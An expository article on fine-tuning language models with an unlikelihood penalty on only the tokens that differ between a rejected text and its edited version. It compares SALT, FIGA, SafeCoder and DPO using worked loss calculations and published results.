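# Unlikelihood training on only the differing tokens of a rejected text

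## Learning from a rejected text and its corrected version

Unlikelihood training on differing tokens is a way to fine-tune a language model on pairs of responses to the same input. The rejected text is an output to avoid, and the preferred text is a better or corrected version of it. A program matches the two texts and picks out the words that occur only in the rejected one. Training then lowers the model's probability for only those words. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) applied the idea to medical notes under the name SALT, and *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) applied it to program code in a system called SafeCoder. Most of the direct tests date from those two years and used models that are small by 2026 standards.

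### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

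p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

For a long text this product is tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short reply the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The reply has probability 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Each token adds its own term, so researchers can train on some terms and leave out others. But each term also depends on all the tokens before it, so the same word can have quite different probabilities in two texts that began to differ a few words earlier.

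A common summary of these numbers is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The three-token reply has a perplexity of about 2.2. Low perplexity means the model assigns the text's tokens high probabilities on average.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Ordinarily, the set contains only good examples, and training minimizes a loss equal to the sum of −log p over their tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A token with probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss and a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11, so training pushes hardest on the good tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

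### Why good examples are not enough

The ordinary loss has a term only for the correct token at each position. Raising that token's probability lowers the total probability of the others, but the loss doesn't single out the token that would be a mistake. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the preferred answers from a public set of ranked dialogues and tracked the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers. Both rose, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this to domain adaptation, meaning that the model became better at dialogue in general, including bad dialogue. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, but the effect should be at least as strong when the rejected text is a near copy of the preferred one, because training on the preferred text then directly trains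 the model on most of the rejected text's wording.

Training a model to imitate text can also teach it to repeat the errors in that text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of this problem. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes so it can fix them, but its own code should resemble the rarer good code in its training data. Similarly, a model should recognise a misconception that half of people hold without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject. Yao and colleagues add that the ordinary loss counts an invented medical fact and a grammatical slip equally.

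### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a loss for tokens that a model should not produce. They wanted to reduce repetition. When their 16-layer model, trained on Wikipedia articles, generated text by always taking the most probable token, 44% of the four-token sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. In one example, the model was continuing a sentence about the languages in a song when it started repeating "Portuguese" and did so to the end.

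The loss applies to negative candidates, meaning tokens that someone has selected for a penalty at a given position. If the model gives a negative candidate the probability p, the penalty is

−log(1 − p)

The penalty is 2.30 when the model gives the unwanted token a probability of p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 0.01 at p = 0.01, so it almost disappears once the token is improbable. Welleck and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a weight and added it to the ordinary loss, so that each training step raised the probability of the correct token and lowered the probabilities of the unwanted ones.

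They chose the candidates by two rules. The first, used during ordinary training, makes every token that has already appeared in the text a candidate, except the correct next one. At the last word of "the cat sat on the mat", the candidates are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". The second rule applies to the model's own output. The model continues a 50-token opening for 100 tokens, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated phrase. The first rule cut the share of duplicate four-token sequences from 44% to 28%, and 1,500 further updates that included the second rule cut it to 6%. Perplexity on held-out text rose only slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. The second rule penalises some tokens of a machine-written text but not their neighbours, an approach that matters later.

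Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the unlikelihood loss to dialogue in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They could still find negative candidates by counting when the problem was copying from the conversation, repetition within a reply or overuse of common words. Counting can't detect contradictions, so for those they used a dataset in which people had labelled pairs of sentences as consistent, neutral or contradictory. They trained on the acceptable replies with the ordinary loss and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of each contradicting reply.

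Before unlikelihood training, Li and colleagues' model gave contradicting replies an average perplexity of 12.5 and neutral replies 36.7, which means it rated contradictions as more likely. Given one of each, it ranked the neutral reply first only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that word overlap partly caused this, because a contradiction often repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. After the training, the model ranked the neutral reply first 78% of the time. The perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

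In one of their examples, a speaker has said that they do not like running. The reply "I love running" contradicts this, and "I despise running" agrees with it. The original model gave the contradictory reply a perplexity of 25.5 and the consistent one 29.9. The retrained model gave them 226.9 and 9.4. The replies differ in only one word, but the penalty on "I love running" also fell on "I" and "running", which the acceptable reply needs too.

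### Where nearly identical pairs come from

Li and colleagues had to look for labelled contradictions, but pairs in which one text is a light correction of the other now arise in large numbers as a by-product of work. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point to writing assistants and coding agents, whose users routinely correct a draft before using it. These users don't have to be paid for feedback, and they have their own reasons to get the text right. In the usual preference data, by contrast, a model produces two answers independently and an annotator picks the better one.

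In the medical notes data of Yao and colleagues, doctors recorded conversations with patients in an app, a small model summarised them, and the doctors or their scribes corrected the summaries during normal work. In one case the model wrote "chest pain" for a patient who had none, and the corrected note reads "Denies chest pain." In another, "Fish oil." became "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day." Both corrections almost entirely add words, so a penalty on tokens found only in the model's version has almost nothing to act on, and the model has to learn from rewards for the added words. Yao and colleagues also warn that an edit does not always mark an error, since some users change a note to suit their own taste.

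Pairs of rejected and corrected text can come from the revision history of program code. When a programmer fixes a security flaw, the repository keeps both versions of the file. He et al. searched hundreds of millions of code changes on GitHub for such fixes and used an automatic code analyser to check that each one removed a vulnerability. Their simplest example is a function that creates an encryption key. The unsafe version sets the key length to 1024 bits, the safe version sets it to 2048, and the rest of the program is identical. Most of their pairs involve more complicated changes.

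Researchers also make pairs by having a stronger model edit a weaker one's answers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo Alpaca-7B's answers, each with a good reference answer, and prompted it to improve them with as few changes as possible. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly had GPT-4-turbo revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts, but without reference answers. One reason to prefer such revisions to fresh answers is that two independent answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and training cannot easily separate those differences from the ones that matter.

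The share of tokens that the two texts have in common is their overlap. Each group measured the amount of change, or its reverse, in its own way:

| Rejected text | Preferred text | Measure | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's medical note | Clinician's edit | Changed tokens | 6.17% | Yao and colleagues |
| Model's medical note | Note written independently | Changed tokens | 45.59% | Yao and colleagues |
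| Code before a security fix | Code after the fix | Changed tokens | about 9% | He and colleagues |
| Alpaca-7B answer | gpt-3.5-turbo revision | Edit operations | 39.38 | Guo and colleagues |
| Alpaca-7B answer | Independent reference answer | Edit operations | 75.69 | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer | GPT-4-turbo revision | Tokens in common (Jaccard) | 43.11% | D'Oosterlinck and colleagues |
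| Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer | Fresh GPT-4-turbo answer | Tokens in common (Jaccard) | 24.35% | D'Oosterlinck and colleagues |

The rows are comparable only within each source. Yao and colleagues counted changed tokens in the preferred text, and most sections of their notes average fewer than eleven words, so the 6.17% figure probably means that clinicians left many summaries unchanged. Yao and colleagues also used the independently written notes as stand-ins for edits, to save the cost of collecting real ones. These stand-ins have about seven times as many changed tokens as real edits, and many of the changes reflect different wording of the same facts.

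The Jaccard figure is the number of tokens that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. If two texts have the same number of distinct tokens, a score of 43% means they share about 60% of them. That is far less overlap than in the clinicians' edits, although the prompt asked for minimal changes. The score is only a rough guide to how similar two texts are, because it ignores word order. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues still measured 39% when they paired two separate answers by the same Llama model.

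In their sample pair, Llama had said that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected this to three, but it also rephrased the opening sentence and added a remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital. A comparison of the two texts marks all of these changes alike, though only one of them corrects a mistake.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The obvious use of such pairs is to apply a general method for learning from preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a shortcut. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it in a later account, DPO trains the language model on the preference data directly, with no separate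 reward model and no reinforcement learning. For an input x with preferred text y⁺ and rejected text y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β · log( p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( p(y⁻ | x) / q(y⁻ | x) ) )

Here p is a text's probability under the model being trained, and q is its probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each inner logarithm measures how much more or less probable a text has become relative to the reference. The formula subtracts the rejected text's value from the preferred text's. The constant β scales this difference and controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and the logistic function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the difference grows. At the start of training p and q are equal, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

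Misra and colleagues describe DPO as one natural way to learn from user edits, with the user's version as y⁺ and the model's draft as y⁻. They see an advantage over fine-tuning on the edited version, because a user may stop editing once the text is "good enough". Such a text is a poor example to imitate but still better than the draft.

In this formula, p(y⁻ | x) is the probability of the entire rejected text. Guo and colleagues object that labeling a whole response as bad does not show which part made it bad. In the encryption example, the error is the number 1024, and the model should still write the import line, the function header and the return statement. Anyone who trains on such a pair has to decide which tokens of the rejected text to penalize.

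## How the loss on differing tokens is built

Yao and colleagues built SALT, short for Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training, to reward or penalise each token separately. SALT penalises the words that an editor removed and rewards the words that the editor kept or added, so the rejected text supplies rewards as well as penalties.

### Matching the texts and marking the tokens

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with a model's note, "patient takes one aspirin daily", which an editor changes to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". A program lines up the two texts in order and leaves a gap wherever one text has a word that the other lacks. Yao and colleagues used the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed to compare proteins, because their app did not log the editors' keystrokes. It produces this sequence alignment:

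| Rejected text | Preferred text | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| patient | patient | match |
| – | doesn't | insertion |
| – | want | insertion |
| – | to | insertion |
| takes | take | substitution |
| one | – | deletion |
| aspirin | aspirin | match |
| daily | – | deletion |

The program then turns the alignment into four masks, which are lists of zeros and ones that say which tokens a loss applies to. Each text has one mask for its changed tokens and another for its unchanged tokens:

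| Text | Words | Changed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | patient, takes, one, aspirin, daily | [0, 1, 1, 0, 1] | [1, 0, 0, 1, 0] |
| Preferred | patient, doesn't, want, to, take, aspirin | [0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1] |

Only "patient" and "aspirin" are shared. "Takes" and "take" count as different, although they differ only in grammar. The actual program compares tokens instead of words, so a tokenizer that splits "takes" into "take" and "s" would give slightly different masks.

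### Adding up the loss

Yao and colleagues state three aims. Training should lower the probability of words that the editor deleted or replaced, reinforce the words that the editor left alone, and raise the probability of words that the editor added. The removed tokens therefore get the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), and all other tokens in both texts get the ordinary loss, −log p. Each kind of token has its own weight w:

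loss = w₁ · Σ −log(1 − p), over the differing tokens of the rejected text
  + w₂ · Σ −log p, over the shared tokens of the rejected text
  + w₃ · Σ −log p, over the differing tokens of the preferred text
  + w₄ · Σ −log p, over the shared tokens of the preferred text

The next table works this out for the aspirin pair with all weights set to 1. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Text | Preceding words | Token | p | Term | Value |
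|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | (none) | patient | 0.90 | −log p | 0.11 |
| Rejected | patient | takes | 0.60 | −log(1 − p) | 0.92 |
| Rejected | patient takes | one | 0.50 | −log(1 − p) | 0.69 |
| Rejected | patient takes one | aspirin | 0.80 | −log p | 0.22 |
| Rejected | patient takes one aspirin | daily | 0.70 | −log(1 − p) | 1.20 |
| Preferred | (none) | patient | 0.90 | −log p | 0.11 |
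| Preferred | patient | doesn't | 0.05 | −log p | 3.00 |
| Preferred | patient doesn't | want | 0.30 | −log p | 1.20 |
| Preferred | patient doesn't want | to | 0.95 | −log p | 0.05 |
| Preferred | patient doesn't want to | take | 0.60 | −log p | 0.51 |
| Preferred | patient doesn't want to take | aspirin | 0.50 | −log p | 0.69 |

The rejected text contributes 3.14 and the preferred text 5.56, for a total of 8.70. The largest term by far comes from "doesn't", the word the model most needs to learn. If an editor changes nothing, every token is shared, so SALT trains on the same note twice.

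### Sign errors in the printed formulas

Two of the paper's equations do not match this description. The equation for the model's note correctly applies the unlikelihood loss to changed tokens and the ordinary loss to unchanged ones, but the equation for the edited note does the same. The changed tokens in an edited note are the ones the editor added, so the printed equation would make "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" less probable. The equation for independently written reference notes has the same error.

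The weights are also a problem. The paper's appendix gives w₁, the weight on the removed tokens, as −1. Minimising the unlikelihood loss lowers p, but a weight of −1 reverses this and would make the removed tokens more probable. The appendix mentions the value −1 in connection with all three equations. If it also applies to the added tokens, the two errors in the equation for the edited note cancel, but the equation for the model's note is still wrong. No single sign for the weights on the changed tokens makes both equations do what Yao and colleagues describe.

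The −1 may come from a different way of writing the penalty. Multiplying log(1 − p) by −1 gives the unlikelihood loss. Multiplying the ordinary loss, −log p, by −1 gives log p, the negated likelihood. Minimizing log p also lowers p, but log p has no lower bound. The experiments probably did not use the signs as printed, because Yao and colleagues' model trained with unlikelihood alone repeated removed words less often than their model trained with likelihood alone.

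A later paper with some of the same authors has a similar error. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, used SALT to make clinical summaries more accurate. They say that the loss promotes shared and added tokens and discourages removed ones, but they print it as

−( α₁ · Σ log p(shared) + α₂ · Σ log p(added) − α₃ · Σ log(1 − p(removed)) )

where the α's are weights. The outer minus sign turns the last term into +α₃ · Σ log(1 − p). That quantity falls as p rises, so with a positive α₃ training would encourage the removed tokens. Changing the inner minus to a plus fixes the formula. Mishra and colleagues also write each probability as if it depended only on the clinical note, with no preceding words of the summary. This must be shorthand.

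The README of the public code, zonghai-yao's *LearnFromHumanEdit*, lists a training script for SALT and a sequence alignment package but does not give the loss. Anyone reimplementing the method from the papers should follow the description in words, then check on a single pair that training makes the removed tokens less probable.

### Why the preceding text matters

In the worked example, the loss penalizes the probability of "daily" after "patient takes one aspirin". It does not directly make "daily" less likely elsewhere. For both the rejected and the preferred text, SALT computes each token's probability from the words before it in the same text.

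The two texts share a context only up to the divergence point, the first position where they differ. Here it comes right after "patient". At that position the loss lowers "takes" and raises "doesn't" in the same probability distribution, so it directly corrects the choice that led to the wrong sentence. Much of the loss's effect comes from this correction. If training cuts the probability of "takes" from 0.6 to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the probability of the whole wrong sentence halves.

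After the divergence point, the terms for the rejected text apply when the model has already made the mistake. The penalty on "one" trains the model not to write "one" after "patient takes". The reward on "aspirin" trains it to write "aspirin" after "patient takes one", which completes more of a false statement. If the model no longer writes "takes" here, these terms matter only through their side effects on similar contexts.

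SALT's penalty is weaker when a text contains several separate errors. If a note gets both a drug and its dose wrong, SALT penalises the wrong dose only after the wrong drug. Once the model has learned to name the right drug, it reaches the dose in a context where the loss never penalised the wrong dose. To avoid the error there, it has to generalise from the penalty after the wrong drug, or learn from the reward on the right dose in the preferred text. The token-level rule of Welleck and colleagues avoids this problem because it penalises unwanted tokens at positions in the correct text.

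The reward on shared tokens causes a more serious problem when the editor only adds words. When the clinician changes "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain," the masks mark both words of the rejected text as unchanged. SALT therefore applies the ordinary loss to them, and training makes the false note more probable. The loss on the preferred text raises the probability of "Denies" as the first word. If these two terms have equal weight and nothing else affects the choice, the loss is lowest when "chest" and "Denies" each have a probability of one half as the first word.

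The same thing happens when the correction comes at the end. When the clinician added a dose to the note "Fish oil.", the full stop remained a shared token. SALT therefore rewards a full stop right after "oil", where the clinician wanted the model to continue. The intended loss produces both conflicts even when all its signs are correct. Yao and colleagues did not measure how much these conflicts matter in practice, but all three edits they print from their clinical data are insertions.

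### Tests on T5-small

In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately on T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters. They first trained it to summarise medical conversations, using notes that annotators had written. They then continued training on 1,279 triplets from 70 visits with seven doctors. Each triplet contained a conversation excerpt, the model's note and the clinician's edit. They trained each variant with five random seeds and scored it with ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between a generated note and the reference on a scale of 0 to 100.

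| Loss on the new edits | Loss on replayed old data | ROUGE-1, edited notes | ROUGE-1, old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | – | 36.07 |
| Likelihood only | none | 57.77 ± 0.28 | 34.27 ± 0.21 |
| Unlikelihood only | none | 57.57 ± 0.66 | 34.47 ± 0.44 |
| Both | none | 58.39 ± 0.57 | 34.79 ± 0.30 |
| Likelihood only | likelihood only | 59.57 ± 0.47 | 35.55 ± 0.32 |
| Both | likelihood only | 59.60 ± 0.52 | 35.43 ± 0.23 |
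| Likelihood only | both | 59.88 ± 0.43 | 36.24 ± 0.36 |
| Both | both | 60.43 ± 0.61 | 36.26 ± 0.40 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. "Likelihood only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the edited notes.

Without replay, the combined loss beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.62 points on the edited notes. Yao and colleagues call this significant, but the two confidence intervals overlap. If the runs are independent, the uncertainty on the difference is about 0.64 points, so the gain is borderline. The score for medical terms also rose, from 61.02 to 62.13, with an uncertainty of about one point on each figure. The combined loss also ranked higher when GPT-4 compared the outputs for 500 of the edited examples.

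ROUGE-1 doesn't show whether a model still makes the mistakes that the editors corrected. For that, Yao and colleagues counted how often each model produced words that the editor had removed, added or kept. They divided each count by the count for ordinary fine-tuning, so a value of 1 means no change:

| Loss | Removed words | Added words | Kept words | Removed medical concepts | Added medical concepts |
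|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood only | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.977 | 0.894 | 0.954 |
| Both | 0.946 | 0.926 | 1.029 | 0.990 | 1.068 |

Training with unlikelihood alone cut the removed words by about 17%, but it also cut the words the editors wanted by 18%. The combined loss cut removed words by only 5% and added words by 7%. Yao and colleagues write that it increased the use of added words, but only their count of medical concepts shows a rise. The removed medical concepts, which probably matter most to a patient, fell by just 1%.

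The penalty did best on notes that the model had already seen in training. Yao and colleagues had the model summarise its old training conversations again and treated the reference notes as if they were edits of the new summaries, so the model's own errors were the only new information in the data. Further ordinary training lowered ROUGE-1 from 36.07 to 35.77, while unlikelihood alone raised it to 37.39 and the combined loss to 36.16. Yao and colleagues think the model had begun to overfit, so more likelihood training on the same notes did harm.

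### Replaying old data

Fine-tuning on new data often damages what a model learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Here, ordinary fine-tuning on the edits lowered the score on the old data from 36.07 to 34.27. With the combined loss, the score fell only to 34.79, and the confidence intervals for the two methods do not overlap, but only just. This result supports the penalty more strongly than the gain on the edited notes does.

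The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old examples into the new training set. Yao and colleagues added one old example for every two new ones. Ordinary replay trains on the old reference notes with the likelihood loss. In their version, RSALT, the model also writes a note for each old conversation, and the program compares that note with the reference and applies the full SALT loss to the pair.

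Ordinary replay raised the score of ordinary fine-tuning on the edited notes by 1.80 points, almost three times the gain from the unlikelihood loss. With ordinary replay, adding unlikelihood on the new edits made almost no difference (59.57 against 59.60). Applying the full loss to both old and new data gave the best result and returned the score on the old data to its original level, though RSALT restored that score equally well when the new edits had only the ordinary loss.

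Yao and colleagues repeated the test with news articles, where the two datasets differ more. They took a model trained to summarise CNN stories and trained it further on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Its score on CNN fell from 36.24 to 26.02 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 28.64 with the combined loss. When they added RSALT, the CNN score rose to 37.71, but the XSum score was about one point lower. The penalty alone prevented only a small part of the forgetting, and the replay in RSALT was far more effective.

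### Larger models and other models' mistakes

Yao and colleagues also trained T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, on the same edits. On the edited notes, the combined loss scored 63.47, compared with 64.28 for ordinary fine-tuning, and adding RSALT raised its score to 64.71. On the old data, the combined loss without RSALT scored 37.10, compared with 36.67 for ordinary fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for these scores.

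The clinicians had edited notes written by T5-small, so T5-large was learning from another model's mistakes. If T5-large already gave a removed word a low probability, the unlikelihood loss had little left to correct. But the rewards on shared tokens still trained it to copy the smaller model's wording.

In 2024, Mishra and colleagues tested SALT on Llama-2 7B, with GPT-4 in place of the clinicians. In one dataset, GPT-4 inserted errors into human-written reference summaries. The originals were the preferred texts and the altered versions were the rejected texts. SALT scored 40.50 on ROUGE-L, a related score based on matching word sequences, compared with 38.03 for ordinary fine-tuning. Medical students judged SALT's summaries more accurate in 74% of direct comparisons.

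In the other dataset, GPT-4 corrected summaries written by a smaller model, and SALT lowered Llama-2's score to 34.70. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections of such weak summaries were too simple to help a stronger model. But Llama-2 had not written the rejected texts in either dataset, so training on another model's mistakes cannot by itself explain the different results. The preferred texts also differed in quality, which matters because the loss rewards most of the preferred text. In a small check of ten samples, medical annotators chose GPT-4's corrected summary over the uncorrected one only 27% of the time.

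### FIGA's token weights

Guo and colleagues developed a similar method, FIGA, in 2023 for the revised Alpaca-7B answers described earlier. It also compares the two texts and gives each token a weight, but it ignores the shared tokens. The loss is

−α · Σ log p(added or substituted tokens) − γ · Σ log p(shared tokens of the preferred text) + β · Σ log p(removed or replaced tokens)

with α = 1, γ = 0 and β = 0.5. The shared tokens of the rejected text have no term at all. For the edit from "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain.", FIGA rewards "Denies" and the full stop and leaves "chest pain" alone, so it avoids SALT's reward for the false note.

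FIGA also uses a different penalty, log p, which is the likelihood loss with its sign reversed. It is −0.69 at p = 0.5, −4.61 at p = 0.01 and −9.21 at p = 0.0001. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making an already improbable token even less likely, whereas the unlikelihood loss is almost zero by then. Because training on negative examples can be unstable, Guo and colleagues penalised only tokens with a probability above about 0.55 (a negative log-probability below 0.6).

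With the invented probabilities for the aspirin pair, FIGA would reward "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take", for a total of 4.76. It would penalise "takes" and "daily" at half weight, which adds −0.43. "One" would not be penalised because its probability is only 0.5. The loss is 4.33, and neither "patient" nor "aspirin" contributes to it.

Guo and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 17,333 pairs and averaged the results of six benchmarks and a reward model:

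| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 31.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.1 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| FIGA without the penalty (β = 0) | 34.2 |
| FIGA with a reward on shared tokens (γ = 0.3) | 33.0 |
| FIGA with the penalty on all removed tokens | 28.1 |

Removing the penalty left most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning intact, so the improvement came mainly from concentrating the reward on the words that the revision had added. The penalty contributed 0.7 points, almost all of it from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score rose from 37.0 to 42.0, while gains and losses on the other measures cancelled out.

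Rewarding shared tokens lowered the average by 1.9 points. This counts against SALT's choice to reward them, though Guo and colleagues rewarded them only in the preferred text and tested on a different task. Removing the probability cutoff, so that every removed token was penalized, lowered performance far more. The model then scored 3.6 points below the original Alpaca-7B.

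## Penalising the whole rejected text compared with penalising only the differences

Building a mask takes extra work, and the mask can mark the wrong tokens, so it is only worth using if it works better than penalising the whole rejected text. Researchers have penalised whole texts in three ways, each of which treats the shared tokens differently: the unlikelihood loss on every token, one unlikelihood loss on the probability of the entire text, and DPO.

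### Unlikelihood on every token

Without a mask, every token of the rejected text adds −log(1 − p) to the loss. In the aspirin pair, the model gave the shared words "patient" and "aspirin" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so they would add 2.30 and 1.61. The three words the editor removed add only 2.81 in total, so more than half of the penalty would fall on words the editor kept.

This imbalance is probably common. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. A training step on the ordinary loss raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, while a step on the unlikelihood loss lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to p. The penalty therefore lowers the logits of high-probability tokens the most, and many of those tokens belong to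 the routine wording that both texts share.

Before the divergence point, the reward in the preferred text and the penalty in the rejected text act on the same probability. If w is the weight on the penalty, the two terms add up to

−log p − w · log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + w). With equal weights, training pulls every such token towards a probability of one half, even if the model started at 0.99. Ten tokens at one half give the correct opening a probability of about 0.1%.

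In *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, Tuan and Wang (2024) derive the same threshold. They attribute the broken language that unlikelihood training can produce to its strong downward push on shared tokens that the model gives high probability, and they recommend the loss for pairs of texts that share little wording. Their analysis assumes that the model's predictions are almost the same in the two texts, which fits light edits well. Penalising whole texts doesn't always break the model's language, since Li and colleagues did so with contradicting replies in 2019 and their model's perplexity on ordinary dialogue barely rose.

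### SafeCoder with and without masks

SafeCoder comes closest to a direct test of masking. He and colleagues compare the unsafe and safe versions of a program with difflib, a standard Python library, and train on the loss

−Σ m⁺ · log p(safe token) − Σ m⁻ · log(1 − p(unsafe token))

where the masks m⁺ and m⁻ are 1 for differing tokens and 0 for shared ones. SafeCoder thus gives shared tokens no reward in either program, whereas SALT rewards them in both. The same training run also includes ordinary instruction examples, 5 or 12 times as many as the security examples, to preserve the model's general abilities.

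He et al. (2024) trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 60 tasks, and the code analyser CodeQL checked them for the relevant vulnerability. After ordinary instruction tuning, the models wrote secure code 59% to 70% of the time. After SafeCoder training, they did so 89% to 93% of the time, and their scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

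He and colleagues then tried the method on two of the models with parts of it removed. The table below includes HumanEval, which measures how often a model's first attempt at a programming problem works.

| Variant | Secure code, StarCoder-1B | HumanEval, StarCoder-1B | Secure code, Phi-2 (2.7B) | HumanEval, Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 20.4% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
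| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9% | 20.1% | 80.3% | 47.1% |
| SafeCoder without unlikelihood | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 19.4% | 90.9% | 46.1% |

Removing the masks lowered security by 12.2 points on StarCoder-1B and 10.6 on Phi-2. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered it by 5.1 and 11.9 points, respectively. StarCoder-1B was therefore more secure with no penalty than with a penalty on the whole unsafe program.

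He and colleagues removed both masks together, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of masking the penalty. Without the masks, the model also trains on every token of the safe program, and on average about 91% of a program's tokens are shared between the safe and unsafe versions. This dilutes the reward, which could explain part of the loss in security. A run that masked only the safe program would separate the two effects, but they don't report one. They also give a single figure for each variant, with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs.

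Both models scored slightly higher on HumanEval without the masks than with them, even though half or more of the unmasked penalty probably fell on shared code. The ordinary instruction examples may have repaired any damage to the models' language as training went on. In this setting, penalising shared tokens seems to have made the security training less effective without harming the models' general ability to write code.

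The lesson also stayed narrow. On types of vulnerability that were absent from the training data, SafeCoder made little difference to three of the four models that He and colleagues tested:

| Model | Change in secure code (points) | Before SafeCoder | After SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +9.7 | 57.7% | 67.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | +1.1 | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | −0.5 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
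| StarCoder-1B | −4.0 | 61.4% | 57.4% |

Penalising the number 1024 in one kind of function call does little to make, say, an unsafe database query less likely. But the test doesn't show whether the masks caused the poor transfer, because He and colleagues did not run the unmasked version on these tasks.

### One penalty on the probability of the whole text

The unlikelihood loss can also apply once, to the probability P of the entire rejected text:

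−log(1 − P)

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters alters the loss fastest. For this loss the gradient is

P/(1 − P) · Σ ∇ log p(token)

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. The factor P/(1 − P) is the same for every token. In a text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, P is about 0.000027, and so is the factor. If the loss applied to each token separately, each would have its own factor p/(1 − p), which is 9. For a text of ordinary length, then, the penalty on P is so small that it teaches the model almost nothing.

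Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022) nevertheless preferred this version in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*. They used two tests of whether a model can combine familiar words in new ways. In SCAN, a model translates a command such as "walk left twice" into a sequence of actions, and in COGS it translates a sentence into a logical formula. Their models often responded to a new command by repeating an output from the training set. To discourage this, Jiang and colleagues replaced one word of a training command and penalised the original output, which was now wrong.

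They compared ways to apply the penalty, using a small three-layer Transformer, the usual type of network for language models. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over five runs:

| Penalty | SCAN (jump) | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 ± 15.61 | 75.90 ± 2.34 |
| Average over all tokens | 1.32 ± 0.43 | 6.16 ± 1.39 |
| Token with the smallest penalty only | 59.97 ± 8.60 | 80.58 ± 0.78 |
| Probability of the whole output | 60.68 ± 8.96 | 80.52 ± 1.13 |

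Averaging the penalty over all tokens destroyed the model. Giving that penalty a smaller weight helped, but penalising the output as a whole still worked better. Jiang and colleagues explain that only a few tokens of the penalised output are wrong. A model can make the whole output improbable by lowering the probability of a few tokens and leaving the others alone, whereas the token-level loss pushes down the probability of every token.

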